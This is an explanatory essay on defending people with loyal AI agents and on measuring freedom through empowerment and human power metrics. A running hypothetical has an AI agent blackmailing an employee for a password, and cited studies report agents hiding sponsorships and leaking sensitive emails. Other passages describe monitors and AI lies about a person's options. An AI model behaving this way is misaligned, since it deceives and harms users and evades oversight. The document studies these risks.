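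Etzioni and Etzioni insist that people keep the final say and that every guardian have an off switch. They also claim that a guardian can be less intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system can't outwit it, just as a circuit breaker is much simpler than the wiring it protects. The comparison is less reassuring for a blackmailing agent because, unlike wiring, the agent might look for a way around its guardian. In their law journal article *Keeping AI Legal*, they also ask whether people should be able to override the AI programs they use. If a user can override her defender, a blackmailer can order her to switch it off, but a defender she can't override looks much like a guardian.

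In a talk reported in Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025), Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT and Stanford, proposed defending people with "loyal agents", private AIs that each act only in their owner's interest. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, have a joint project to develop such agents, called *Loyal Agents*. The main concern is that shopping and service agents will secretly favour vendors or platforms. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* similarly calls for an agent that resists hidden kickbacks. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law journal paper, describes a more combative role, in which people's own agents question and contest decisions made by institutions' AI systems.

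A loyal agent with access to the employee's inbox could recognise the message as a threat, save a copy as evidence and draft a report to the security team, while leaving the decision to her. It would have no authority to shut the blackmailer down or delete its copy of the emails. Her employer might not even allow it into the company's mail. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, says that businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers against tools that help consumers, and that Amazon and other companies are now successfully doing the same to people who shop with AI agents. A personal defender therefore needs a right of access as well as good software.

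Such an agent also needs to be loyal in practice, and today's agents often aren't. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a preprint Pentland wrote with Cheong, Hua and others, argues that current agents cannot meet the duties the law imposes on human agents such as lawyers and brokers. The company that trains a model, the company that runs it and the developer who builds a product on it all influence what the agent does, and the user can't see most of this. The preprint cites a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. Outsiders can also take over an agent. In another study the preprint cites, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive information, including medical records, after someone who was not their owner made the request sound urgent.

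The second result is especially bad for the employee, because a defender that gives her mail away this easily becomes another way for a blackmailer to get the clinic's emails. Schneier on Security's *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025) recommends letting users decide who can see which parts of this kind of personal data, withdraw access quickly, and check afterwards who has looked. Running the agent on her own computer would also help. But as a commenter on the forum post *Guardian Angels* points out, ordinary consumer hardware can't run the best models, so most people would depend on servers that an attacker could shut down or turn against them.

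Even a secure and obedient defender has to know what its user's interests are. *Guardian Angels* asks whether a personal AI should help a woman addicted to sports betting find better odds or help her stop. A similar problem arises if the employee tells her agent to send the password, because loyalty could mean either obeying her or trying to change her mind.

Recent policy work puts the duty of loyalty on companies instead of software. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford, argue that an AI agent is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages, so a duty placed on it would be unenforceable. They would have the law impose four obligations on the companies that develop and deploy agents in sensitive areas such as health and finance:

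- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
- Keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners against their interests.
- Use the data it collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she agrees to more.
- Get her consent before certain high-stakes actions.

A bill that US senator Mark Warner drafted in June 2026 would also forbid agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense, but it was still a discussion draft when the brief came out. Compliance is also hard to check, because users rarely see the options their agents passed over. The Stanford project plans to publish loyalty ratings, and it commissioned Greenwood to develop a framework for testing agents (*Loyal Agent Evals*, 2026). Neither the brief nor the preprint is peer-reviewed, and American law journals usually rely on student editors instead of peer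 review.

The brief's obligations would protect the employee from her own agent's provider, but the blackmailing agent works for someone else, or for no one, and owes her no loyalty. If its owner wanted the password, greater loyalty to him could make it more dangerous to her. The law limits this danger in human agents by holding them personally liable for wrongs they commit on someone else's behalf. Cheong and colleagues doubt that liability can deter software, which has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

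## How can freedom of choice be measured?

*Freedom Is All We Need* uses a score based on how free people feel, which an AI could raise by drugging them. A measure of what people can actually do would not have that weakness. The simplest one counts their options. Computer scientists have mostly worked with a more refined measure called empowerment, which also reflects how reliably a person's actions work.

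### Counting options

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu looked for a way to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, without considering what anyone prefers. They proposed three axioms:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
- Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

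Together, these axioms allow only one ranking, by the number of options. The first axiom implies that a café serving only tea offers as much freedom as one serving only coffee. The third implies that the two remain equal if both add juice. Swapping drinks one at a time shows that any two menus of the same length offer equal freedom. The second axiom ranks a menu of two drinks above a menu of one, and the third extends this to longer menus.

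The result is hard to accept, even though the axioms look harmless. Under this rule, someone who can travel only by train has as much freedom as someone who can travel only in a blue car. If each of them also gets a red car, the first person can choose between rail and road, while the second can only choose a colour, but the rule still ranks them as equally free. Pattanaik and Xu recognised this problem themselves. Amartya Sen also objected to the first axiom, arguing that three dreadful options do not offer as much freedom as three good ones. Economists have since proposed rankings that group similar options together, or that count only options a reasonable person might choose, but these require someone to decide what counts as similar or reasonable.

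### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a way for a robot or an animal to tell good situations from bad ones when it has no particular task. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early work, gives the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared.

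Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into the later state of the world:

Empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

- A is the person's action, or a sequence of actions that she fixes in advance.
- S is the state of the world afterwards, as far as she can sense it.
- H(S), the entropy of S, is an observer's uncertainty about that state before learning what she did. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.
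- H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows her action.
- I(A; S), the mutual information, is the difference between the two, or how much her action reveals about the result.
- "Max" means that the calculation uses whichever pattern of actions makes this difference largest.

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. It comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where it is the most information that a noisy telephone line can reliably carry. Here the person's actions are the message sent, the world is the line, and the later state is what is received.

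Suppose a lift has four buttons, each of which always takes the passenger to a different room. If she presses them equally often, an observer has four equally likely rooms to guess among, so H(S) is 2 bits. Once the observer knows which button she pressed, the room is certain, so H(S | A) is 0 and the difference is 2 bits. Pressing the first button half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time gives 1.79 bits, and always pressing the first gives 0. Empowerment is the highest value that any pattern gives, so it is 2 bits even for a passenger who always goes to the same room.

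Now suppose there are two buttons and two rooms, and each button leads to the right room 90% of the time and to the other room 10% of the time. If she presses them equally often, H(S) is 1 bit. Even when the observer knows the button, some uncertainty remains:

H(S | A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Her empowerment is therefore about 0.53 bits, just over half the 1 bit that two perfect buttons would give her. If a failed press left her in the lift instead, the figure would be 0.9 bits, because a failed press could not be mistaken for a press of the other button.

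At 50% reliability the buttons make no difference and her empowerment is 0. At 0%, when each button always leads to the wrong room, her empowerment is a full bit again, because the room depends entirely on the button. This does her no harm if she knows that someone has swapped the buttons, but if she doesn't, she will always end up in the wrong room. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a similar result for a related quantity, how much events reveal about which goal a person was pursuing. Rewiring the controls so that every goal produces the outcome of a different one does not change this quantity, even though the person now achieves none of her goals.

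Salge and colleagues show that when every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. In this case, it ranks situations in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's rule would rank the sets of reachable states. The first demonstration used a maze in which an agent could step north, south, east or west, or stay put. In open space, five moves give it 3,125 sequences, but these lead to only 61 different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. Empowerment is lower near a wall. Counting destinations instead of sequences removes exact duplicates, but two squares still count separately even if nobody cares about the difference between them.

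### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Early work used empowerment to guide an agent by its own options. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot should also look after the empowerment of the person it works with. Under the three laws, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction, a robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey humans unless this breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. Asimov's stories were about the conflicts and loopholes in these laws (Quanta Magazine, 2017).

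Salge and Polani replace each of Asimov's three laws of robotics with a quantity. They use the person's empowerment in place of the law to protect her, the robot's own empowerment in place of the law to protect itself, and the influence of her actions on the robot in place of the law to obey. Nobody then has to list every kind of harm in advance. Breaking her arm, locking her in a room and leaving her stuck on a roof all reduce her empowerment, and killing her reduces it to zero. Keeping her indoors for her own safety would also lower it, so the measure discourages overprotection. The robot doesn't need to understand human language, and the same calculation applies to robots with very different bodies.

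The evidence consists of proof-of-principle scenarios, and Polani's *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017) claims only that empowerment might address several of the original goals of Asimov's laws. Empowerment would also miss some harms. For example, a robot that caused a person pain without injuring her might leave all her options intact. Asimov's laws have an order of priority, so a designer would have to decide how much of the robot's own empowerment to give up for the person's. If the robot's empowerment counted for too much, the robot would have a reason to gather power for itself.

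### Cheaper substitutes

Empowerment is hard to calculate outside small puzzles. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with a guess at how often to take each action and repeatedly shifts weight towards actions with more distinctive results. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too slow for a robot that has to act in real time. Looking further ahead makes it slower still, since five possible moves at each of ten steps give almost 10 million sequences. Researchers who wanted an AI to raise another agent's empowerment therefore looked for something easier to compute.

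Du and colleagues (2020) simulated the person acting at random many times and measured how widely the final states were spread. This spread is a reasonable substitute for empowerment when actions have predictable results. But *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that empowerment rises with the variety of possible futures and falls with the unpredictability of each action's effect, and spread measures only the variety. Somebody in a rowing boat in a storm could end up almost anywhere, so the spread would be wide even though they couldn't choose where they went.

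Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) counted the states that the other agent could reach. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), which studies how assistants affect bystanders, describes this measure as simpler because it needs only the agent's states and not its actions. Yang and colleagues also identify a weakness in measures of reachability. A person may be able to reach a state only because someone else can put her there. For example, a bus passenger can reach every stop on the route, but she has no control over where she gets off if the driver decides for her.

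Myers and colleagues (2024) used learned representations, which work better in complicated environments. One neural network turns a situation and an action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a later situation. Training makes the lists similar when the later situation followed from the action, and dissimilar when the pairing is random. The similarity scores indicate how much more likely an action made a given result. Averaging them gives an estimate of the mutual information without having to list every state.

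This method also estimates a different quantity, *effective* empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. The original definition uses the best possible pattern of actions, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls that quantity potential empowerment. The passenger who always presses the first of four buttons has 2 bits of potential empowerment but no effective empowerment, so an AI that tried to maximise effective empowerment would lose nothing by disconnecting the other three. The measure therefore gives little weight to many freedoms that people value but rarely use, such as the right to leave a job or a country. One advantage is that it doesn't count controls that a person has never learned to use.

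Researchers are still improving the estimates. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) uses recorded behaviour to measure the influence of whole skills instead of single actions.

### Language models

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applied the learned approach to AI agents that read and write text. It measured the agents' own empowerment to see whether this could indicate an agent's general ability without anyone having to write test tasks. In text, the same state can be described in many ways, and a program that simply counts states will treat each new wording as a new state. The method therefore first converts each description into numbers that reflect its meaning.

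They checked the estimates on two puzzles small enough to calculate the right answer: moving around a grid, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between rods. The estimates ranked the states in nearly the right order (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). When they varied the wording of the grid puzzle, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for direct counting.

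The results on more realistic tasks were mixed. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, models with higher empowerment did better on three of the four kinds of site (correlations of 0.83 to 0.94), but not on the shopping site, where the hard part was reasoning about prices. The correlation for the pooled results was only 0.39. In a simulated airline's customer service, three models of increasing size had empowerment scores of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, which matched the order of their performance. In a retail version of the test, where none of them passed more than 7% of the tasks, the order of the scores was reversed. The smaller models kept inventing invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message, and the method counted those messages as influence over the world. Another model got a high score on a simulated copy of Reddit partly because it went to outside websites, such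 as the real Reddit, in 40% of its runs.

In an experiment more directly relevant to protecting people, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration page, so that an agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the estimates contain noticeable errors, but the difference was statistically significant. It came mainly from the password, since the difference for usernames alone was not significant.

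A monitor based on this might notice when an agent gains access it shouldn't have, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. In the password case, it might raise an alarm when the blackmailer logs in as administrator, but by then the employee would already have given in. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out influence over what other agents believe and decide, which is how the blackmailer gets the password.

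In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model that suggests code as a programmer types. They trained it to increase the programmer's empowerment instead of its own. Such assistants often write too much, so the programmer accepts a long passage and then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

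One method cuts existing programs at random points and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of text is. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold, which was about 80% in the simulated tests. If the next three words each have a probability of 95% and the fourth has 50%, the combined probability after each word is 95%, 90%, 86% and 43%, so the assistant learns to write three words and stop.

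The new method was tested on 554 programming problems, with another AI model playing the programmer. The smallest assistant, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, more than doubled the simulated programmer's success rate compared with the strongest alternative. Then 18 people each tried two assistants for 15 minutes, without knowing which was which. One used the new method, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

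| Result of the user study | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would more enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. Participants also tended to find the new assistant's suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Participants may simply have liked fewer and shorter interruptions. The simulations partly address this possibility, since an assistant limited to 10 tokens had a similar acceptance rate with two of the three models but solved fewer problems. The user study did not include that comparison and used a far lower probability threshold, about 6%. All participants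 worked on short competition-style problems, and an AI model generated the "human" programs in the training data.

Whether the method measures empowerment is also debatable, because it never calculates how much control the programmer has over the finished program. It relies instead on the fact that an action can't carry more information than its own unpredictability, so predictable text carries little. But an unpredictable choice, such as a variable's name, may make no difference to what the program does.

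Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the idea to assistants that take predictable actions on a person's behalf. That works for boilerplate code, but somebody who has voted for the same party for 40 years is also predictable, and an assistant that cast her vote would not make her freer. Enjoying an assistant for 15 minutes also doesn't show that it leaves a person with more control in the long run. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that systems optimised for short-term satisfaction may undermine their users' longer-term empowerment.

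### Options that disappear when someone uses them

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes a maxim from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." An AI that followed this maxim too closely would be a bad co-pilot. In simulations where an AI shares the controls with a human pilot, an assistant that gives too much weight to the pilot's empowerment will keep the craft hovering while the pilot tries to land, because landing would end the flight and the pilot's ability to go in any direction.

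Salge and colleagues had already warned that an AI maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal with low empowerment. The simulation exaggerates the problem because it stops at touchdown. A calculation covering the next few hours would favour landing, since a real pilot who lands can get out and go home, whereas one who hovers runs out of fuel. But looking further ahead doesn't help with choices that permanently close off other options. Someone who accepts a job in one city turns down jobs in others, and an assistant that kept postponing her reply to preserve her options would prevent her from taking any of them.

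The usual remedy is to give the assistant a second aim, such as completing the pilot's task, and choose a weight for each. Suppose landing earns 10 points but reduces empowerment by 6 bits. If each bit is worth 1 point, the assistant lands, but if each is worth 2, it hovers. The right weight depends on how much the pilot wants to land, and the assistant has to know that landing is the task. Empowerment appealed to researchers because it was goal-agnostic, meaning an assistant could use it to help people without knowing or guessing what they want, and this remedy gives up part of that advantage.

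### One apple or eight pieces

Suppose a person has an apple in front of her, and an AI is deciding whether to cut it into eight pieces. Whether this increases her empowerment depends on how its world model describes the apple:

| What the description records | Whole apple | Eight pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she takes any apple | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| How many pieces she takes | 1 bit | 3.2 bits |
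| Which pieces she takes | 1 bit | 8 bits |
| Which pieces she takes, if she has a knife and time to cut it | just over 8 bits | 8 bits |

Under the third description, the AI should cut the apple, because she can then take any of 256 combinations of pieces. Under the fourth, it should leave the apple alone, because she could make any of those combinations herself or keep the apple whole. Under the first, the AI has no reason to prefer either action. The definition of empowerment doesn't determine which description is right.

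In every application, researchers have to choose which parts of the future state the measure counts. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) notes that a robot's ability to push a box doesn't count if its sensors don't register the box. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a mathematical "sensor" to select the parts that count. This is reasonable when an engineer is designing a robot for a known job, but when the measure is supposed to represent a person's freedom, whoever chooses the sensor is deciding which of her freedoms matter.

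Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which the choice goes badly wrong. A person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it, and a robot can give her one of two sets of controls. The first is a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each step she can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second set lets her reach whichever goal she wants. She can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the useless switches, and adding more switches would raise their score further.

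They designed this case to make the measure fail, and it may work better in ordinary situations. In 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each, they compared empowerment with how much outcomes revealed about the person's goal. The two measures ranked the states similarly overall but agreed on the best state only 58% of the time. Every outcome in those environments was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches to skew the measure. Agreement could be much worse in environments that have them.

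Counting the goals a person can attain, instead of the states they can reach, would avoid valuing a board of seven switches just for its many arrangements. Heitzig and Potham take this approach with their human power metric. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they object that empowerment ignores whether people can attain their goals. But someone also has to choose which goals to count, and if the list included every arrangement of the switches, the board would look valuable again.

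### Options that exist only in someone's mind

A person is in a room with a closed door and a lever. If she believes the lever opens the door, she expects to be able to stay or leave, and her perceived empowerment is 1 bit. If she believes the lever does nothing, her perceived empowerment is 0. An AI could therefore raise her perceived empowerment by telling her the lever works, whether or not this is true.

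Information can make people freer. *Active Inference* (2026) describes a case in which an agent can visit a cue that resolves its uncertainty about a hidden state. After visiting the cue, the agent expects each of its actions to have a different result, and so perceives more control. But perceived control depends only on what the agent expects, so a convincing false cue could increase it just as much.

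Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which depends on its world model. Rewarding an AI for a person's actual empowerment removes the reward for lying to her about her options, but it can also remove the reward for telling her the truth. Suppose she is in a room with a working lever that would let her out. The standard calculation gives her the full bit of empowerment whether or not she knows about the lever, because it assumes she will use her controls in the best possible way. The AI then gains nothing by telling her, and she stays in the room.

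An AI that lies may lose people's trust, and then it can no longer help them by telling them things. This gives it some reason to be honest if it deals with the same person repeatedly and she can check what it says. She will discover the truth about the lever as soon as she pulls it, but people discover some lies only after the harm is done. Suppose the scheduling assistant in the password case falsely told the employee that the blackmailer had deleted its copy of her emails. She would believe that she could keep both the password and her secret, so her perceived options would increase. She would refuse to send the password, and her colleagues would receive the emails at five o'clock.

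A better measure would predict what a person would do given her beliefs, and then work out what would actually happen. An AI could not raise her score by falsely telling her that a broken lever opens a door, because pulling it would not open the door, but it could raise her score by telling her about a working lever. This measure requires a model of how people behave, including the mistakes they make, and Heitzig and Potham base their human power metric on such a model.

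## What would an AI do if it tried to increase human power?

Heitzig and Potham would give an AI a single objective, to increase human power, meaning people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have. For each goal on a long list, the AI estimates how likely a person would be to reach it if she tried, allowing for the mistakes people make. It then favours actions that raise these chances and spread them evenly. It does not try to find out what anybody wants. Their papers call the AI a robot, but it could also be software.

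*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* builds the objective in layers, from a single goal to the whole future of a population. At each layer it lists axioms, which are properties the formula ought to have, and proves how far they narrow down the formula. In some layers the axioms determine the formula almost completely. Where they leave a real choice, the paper makes it by considering how the robot ought to behave.

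### One person's power

The bottom layer is C, the chance that a person would reach a particular goal if she pursued it, reduced for delay. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which she is in the kitchen. If the world is already in one of them, C is 1. If the world has reached an end state outside the goal, C is 0. Otherwise:

C now = γ × the expected value of C at the next step

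The discount γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The expected value accounts for chance, the robot's policy, her errors, and what other people do, averaged over the goals they might have. In one simple model of her errors, she picks the wrong action a fixed share of the time. In another, called Boltzmann-rational, she is more likely to pick better actions but never certain to, and β sets how reliable she is.

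Six axioms constrain C, but this formula isn't the only one that satisfies them. Averaging the squares of the chances and then taking the square root would also satisfy them. The paper calls the plain discounted probability a pragmatic choice, the simplest one that fits.

The next layer, I, is the human power metric itself. It combines the chances for all n goals:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ)

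Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so goals she can reach only unreliably count for less. If each of the two lift buttons leads to the right room 90% of the time, then with ζ = 2 and no discount the sum is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, which gives 0.70 bits, compared with 1 bit for perfect buttons. Unlike empowerment, the power metric depends only on whether she gets where she wanted to go, so it is the same whether a failed press leads to the other room or leaves her in the lift. If somebody secretly swapped two perfect buttons, each goal would contribute nothing.

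Here the axioms determine much more of the formula. Renaming the goals or adding an unreachable one must not change the result, and together with some technical conditions this means the formula must be a sum over the goals. Another axiom requires the formula to favor reliability. At ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone with four goals that each succeed half the time has 0 bits. Delaying everything equally must not change which of two situations is better, so the formula must raise C to a power, as in C². Finally, the power from independent choices must add up, so the formula needs a logarithm. For example, someone choosing among three lunches and two routes home has six combined goals, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 2.

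Only ζ remains open. The paper's main argument for setting it to 2 is symmetry. If k outcomes are equally likely whatever a person does, her power at ζ = 2 is −log₂ k, the mirror image of the log₂ k she would have if she controlled the outcome completely. This symmetry isn't evidence that people value reliability to exactly this degree. It is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's requirements, coverage, which says that every state must satisfy at least one goal, so that nobody's power falls below zero. In the lift, coverage adds a goal such as "stay here", which she has already attained. This raises the sum to 2.62 and her power to 1.39 bits, about twice the earlier figure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, drop coverage and assume that nobody has attained any goal at the start.

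The list of goals has a larger effect than ζ. A plain sum gives every goal the same weight, so being able to paint a fence green counts as much as being able to keep a job. If the list includes forty shades of green, being able to paint the fence counts forty times as much as being able to keep the job. The paper acknowledges this and suggests, in an appendix, making every state of the world a goal, so that nobody can bias the sum by choosing which goals to list. But that would bring back the problem of the seven useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention another manuscript on how an AI with this kind of objective can game the choice of goals. They do not claim that any of the measures they study would be a safe objective on its own.

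### Everyone's power at one moment

The next layer, P, combines the power of everybody in the robot's world model:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

At ξ (xi) = 1, each person's term is 1 divided by the number of goals she can reliably reach. If two people have 3 bits and 1 bit, they can reach eight and two goals respectively, so the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625 and P is 0.68. If both have 2 bits, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 and P is 1. The total number of bits is the same, but the robot prefers the even split. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the theory, in which taking one option from someone who has many must be offset by at least two new options for someone equally well off, or at least five for someone with twice as many.

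Equal power doesn't always mean equal shares of money or tools. Suppose a person's power in bits equals the square of their share of some resource. Splitting the resource equally between two people gives each 0.25 bits, and their terms add up to 1.68. Giving it all to one person gives that person 1 bit and the other 0 bits, and the terms add up to 1.5. A smaller sum means a higher P, so the robot would give one person everything. This case is extreme, since the paper predicts equal splits whenever power grows in proportion to resources or more slowly.

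The axioms fix everything in this formula except ξ, which sets how strongly the robot protects the person with the least power. The paper proves that if the robot takes away someone's last binary choice, leaving her one option instead of two, no gain to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who also had two options can make up for it. At ξ = 1, that is one other person. While both have two options, their terms sum to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes away her choice, her term becomes 1 and his stays above zero however powerful he becomes, so the sum always rises above 1.

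The protection fails when there is a third person. The three people's terms initially sum to 1.5. If the robot takes one person's last choice and gives the other two eight options each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the robot accepts the trade. At ξ = 2 the guarantee holds against gains to three others, but ξ would have to be about 33 for it to hold against gains to everyone alive. A robot with that setting would attend almost entirely to whoever had the least power. The paper acknowledges that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defends it with the idea that each individual has some minimal rights.

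The formula also penalizes population growth. One person with 2 bits gives a P of 2, while two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1. One of the axioms treats a person with unlimited power as if she were not there, so adding anyone with less lowers the score. Read literally, that gives the robot a reason to discourage births. The paper says only that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings.

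### The future and the robot's choice

For the future, the robot adds up similar terms over time, with a discount γᵣ of its own, and then averages over everything that might happen:

S = 2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ 2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ² 2^(−ηP₂) + …

L = −log₂ (the expected value of S^ρ)

P₀ is everyone's power now, P₁ their power at the next step, and so on. Positive values of η (eta) and ρ (rho) penalize uneven power over time and uncertainty about power. For example, at η = ρ = 1, a guaranteed 2 bits at a single moment contributes 0.25 to the sum. An even chance of 3 bits or 1 bit contributes an average of 0.3125, so the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 1.68 bits.

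The axioms alone don't require either kind of caution. For both time and uncertainty, they allow forms that penalize variation, reward it, or ignore it. Heitzig and Potham pick the cautious form because they want a cautious robot. Setting ρ = 1 also lets the robot calculate L one step at a time and makes the score match the one in the 2025 paper.

Every moment adds to S, and a smaller S is better, so a short future can score better than a long one. Suppose γᵣ = 0.99 and one person will have 3 bits for ever. Each moment contributes 1/8, and the discounted total is 12.5. Now suppose a catastrophe leaves her with 0 bits and the world model ends there. The final moment contributes 1 and nothing follows, so the catastrophe scores better. If the model instead keeps running with her at 0 bits, the total is 100 and the robot avoids the catastrophe. Heitzig and Potham's examples avoid this problem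 because a coma or the robot's destruction lasts for ever in them, but anyone who builds a world model for this objective would have to make such outcomes last for ever too.

Finally, the robot chooses its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. Each extra bit of score multiplies an action's relative probability by 2^βᵣ. At βᵣ = 5, the value in the 2025 experiment, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely, and one that scores a tenth of a bit higher is 1.4 times as likely. According to the paper, its metrics probably miss some aspects of power, and a robot that always took the highest-scoring action might sacrifice those aspects. The drawback of choosing at random is that the robot sometimes takes an action that it calculates to be worse.

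| Layer | What the axioms settle | What Heitzig and Potham chose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching a goal (C) | It depends on some kind of average of the next step's values | Ordinary probability with a constant discount |
| One person's power (I) | Everything except ζ, which must exceed 1 | ζ = 2 |
| Everyone's power now (P) | Everything except ξ, which must be positive | ξ = 1 in 2025, left open in 2026 |
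| Power over time | One of three forms | The form that penalises unevenness |
| Uncertain futures (L) | One of three forms | The form that penalises uncertainty |
| The robot's policy | Higher-scoring actions are more likely | The standard Boltzmann rule |

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham work out how such a robot would behave in very small situations that contain only the people and actions they mention.

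In the first, the robot decides how many options to offer. It limits the number because a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes with a longer menu, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible. The best number is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about six for a person with β = 2 and a robot with ζ = 2. That person's power is 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty.

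According to the paper, the robot will avoid overwhelming people, but the formula protects them less than this suggests. With six options, this person picks the one she wants only 60% of the time. The robot offers a more capable person more options, and at ζ = 2 it keeps adding them until she succeeds only slightly more than half the time. Keeping her success rate near 90% would require a ζ of about 10. The fault may lie in the model of human error, in which a person is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options, rather than in the idea of limiting options.

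Next, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and makes a mistake 10% of the time whenever she gives or confirms an order. The robot decides in advance how many confirmations to require, and if she fails to confirm, they start again. With one confirmation, there is an 81% chance that her order and confirmation are both right, an 18% chance that they disagree, and a 1% chance that she confirms a mistake. Each step of delay counts against her, with a discount factor of 0.99.

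| Confirmations after the order | Discounted chance of getting what she wants |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| One | 96.4% |
| Two | 95.8% |

One confirmation is best. The 2025 paper recommended two for the same person because its formula left out the delay in the final, successful round. The result assumes a robot that counts only her power at that moment. Heitzig and Potham argued in 2025 that a robot that also counted her later power would ask more often, since an irreversible action ends her ability to change her mind. Unlike the co-pilot that hovers forever to keep the pilot's options open, this robot would still obey eventually, they say, because never obeying would leave her no chance of getting either A or B.

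The robot also has a reason to make promises. Suppose it can do A or B, there are two buttons, and ζ = 2. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a perfectly rational person can get whichever task she wants, so she has 1 bit of power. If it does A without waiting for her, she has 0 bits. If it privately plans to respond to the buttons but leaves them unlabelled, she has to guess. She then has a one-half chance of achieving each goal, and her power is −1 bit, which by this metric is worse for her than having no choice.

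More generally, the 2026 paper proves that if the robot can commit to any plan at the start, it does best to commit to the one it would have followed anyway. The proof assumes one perfectly rational person who believes the robot's commitments. The 2025 version needed a stranger assumption, that people always expect the worst action the robot has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham said they included it to encourage commitments, not because it was realistic. Real people can't absorb every detail of a complicated plan, so a real robot would have to decide which parts to tell them.

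The paper claims, without formal proof, that the robot should also follow social norms. If most people expect others to drive on the right, they will drive on the right themselves, and a robot that drives on the left will cause collisions that reduce people's power.

### Dangerous gifts and off switches

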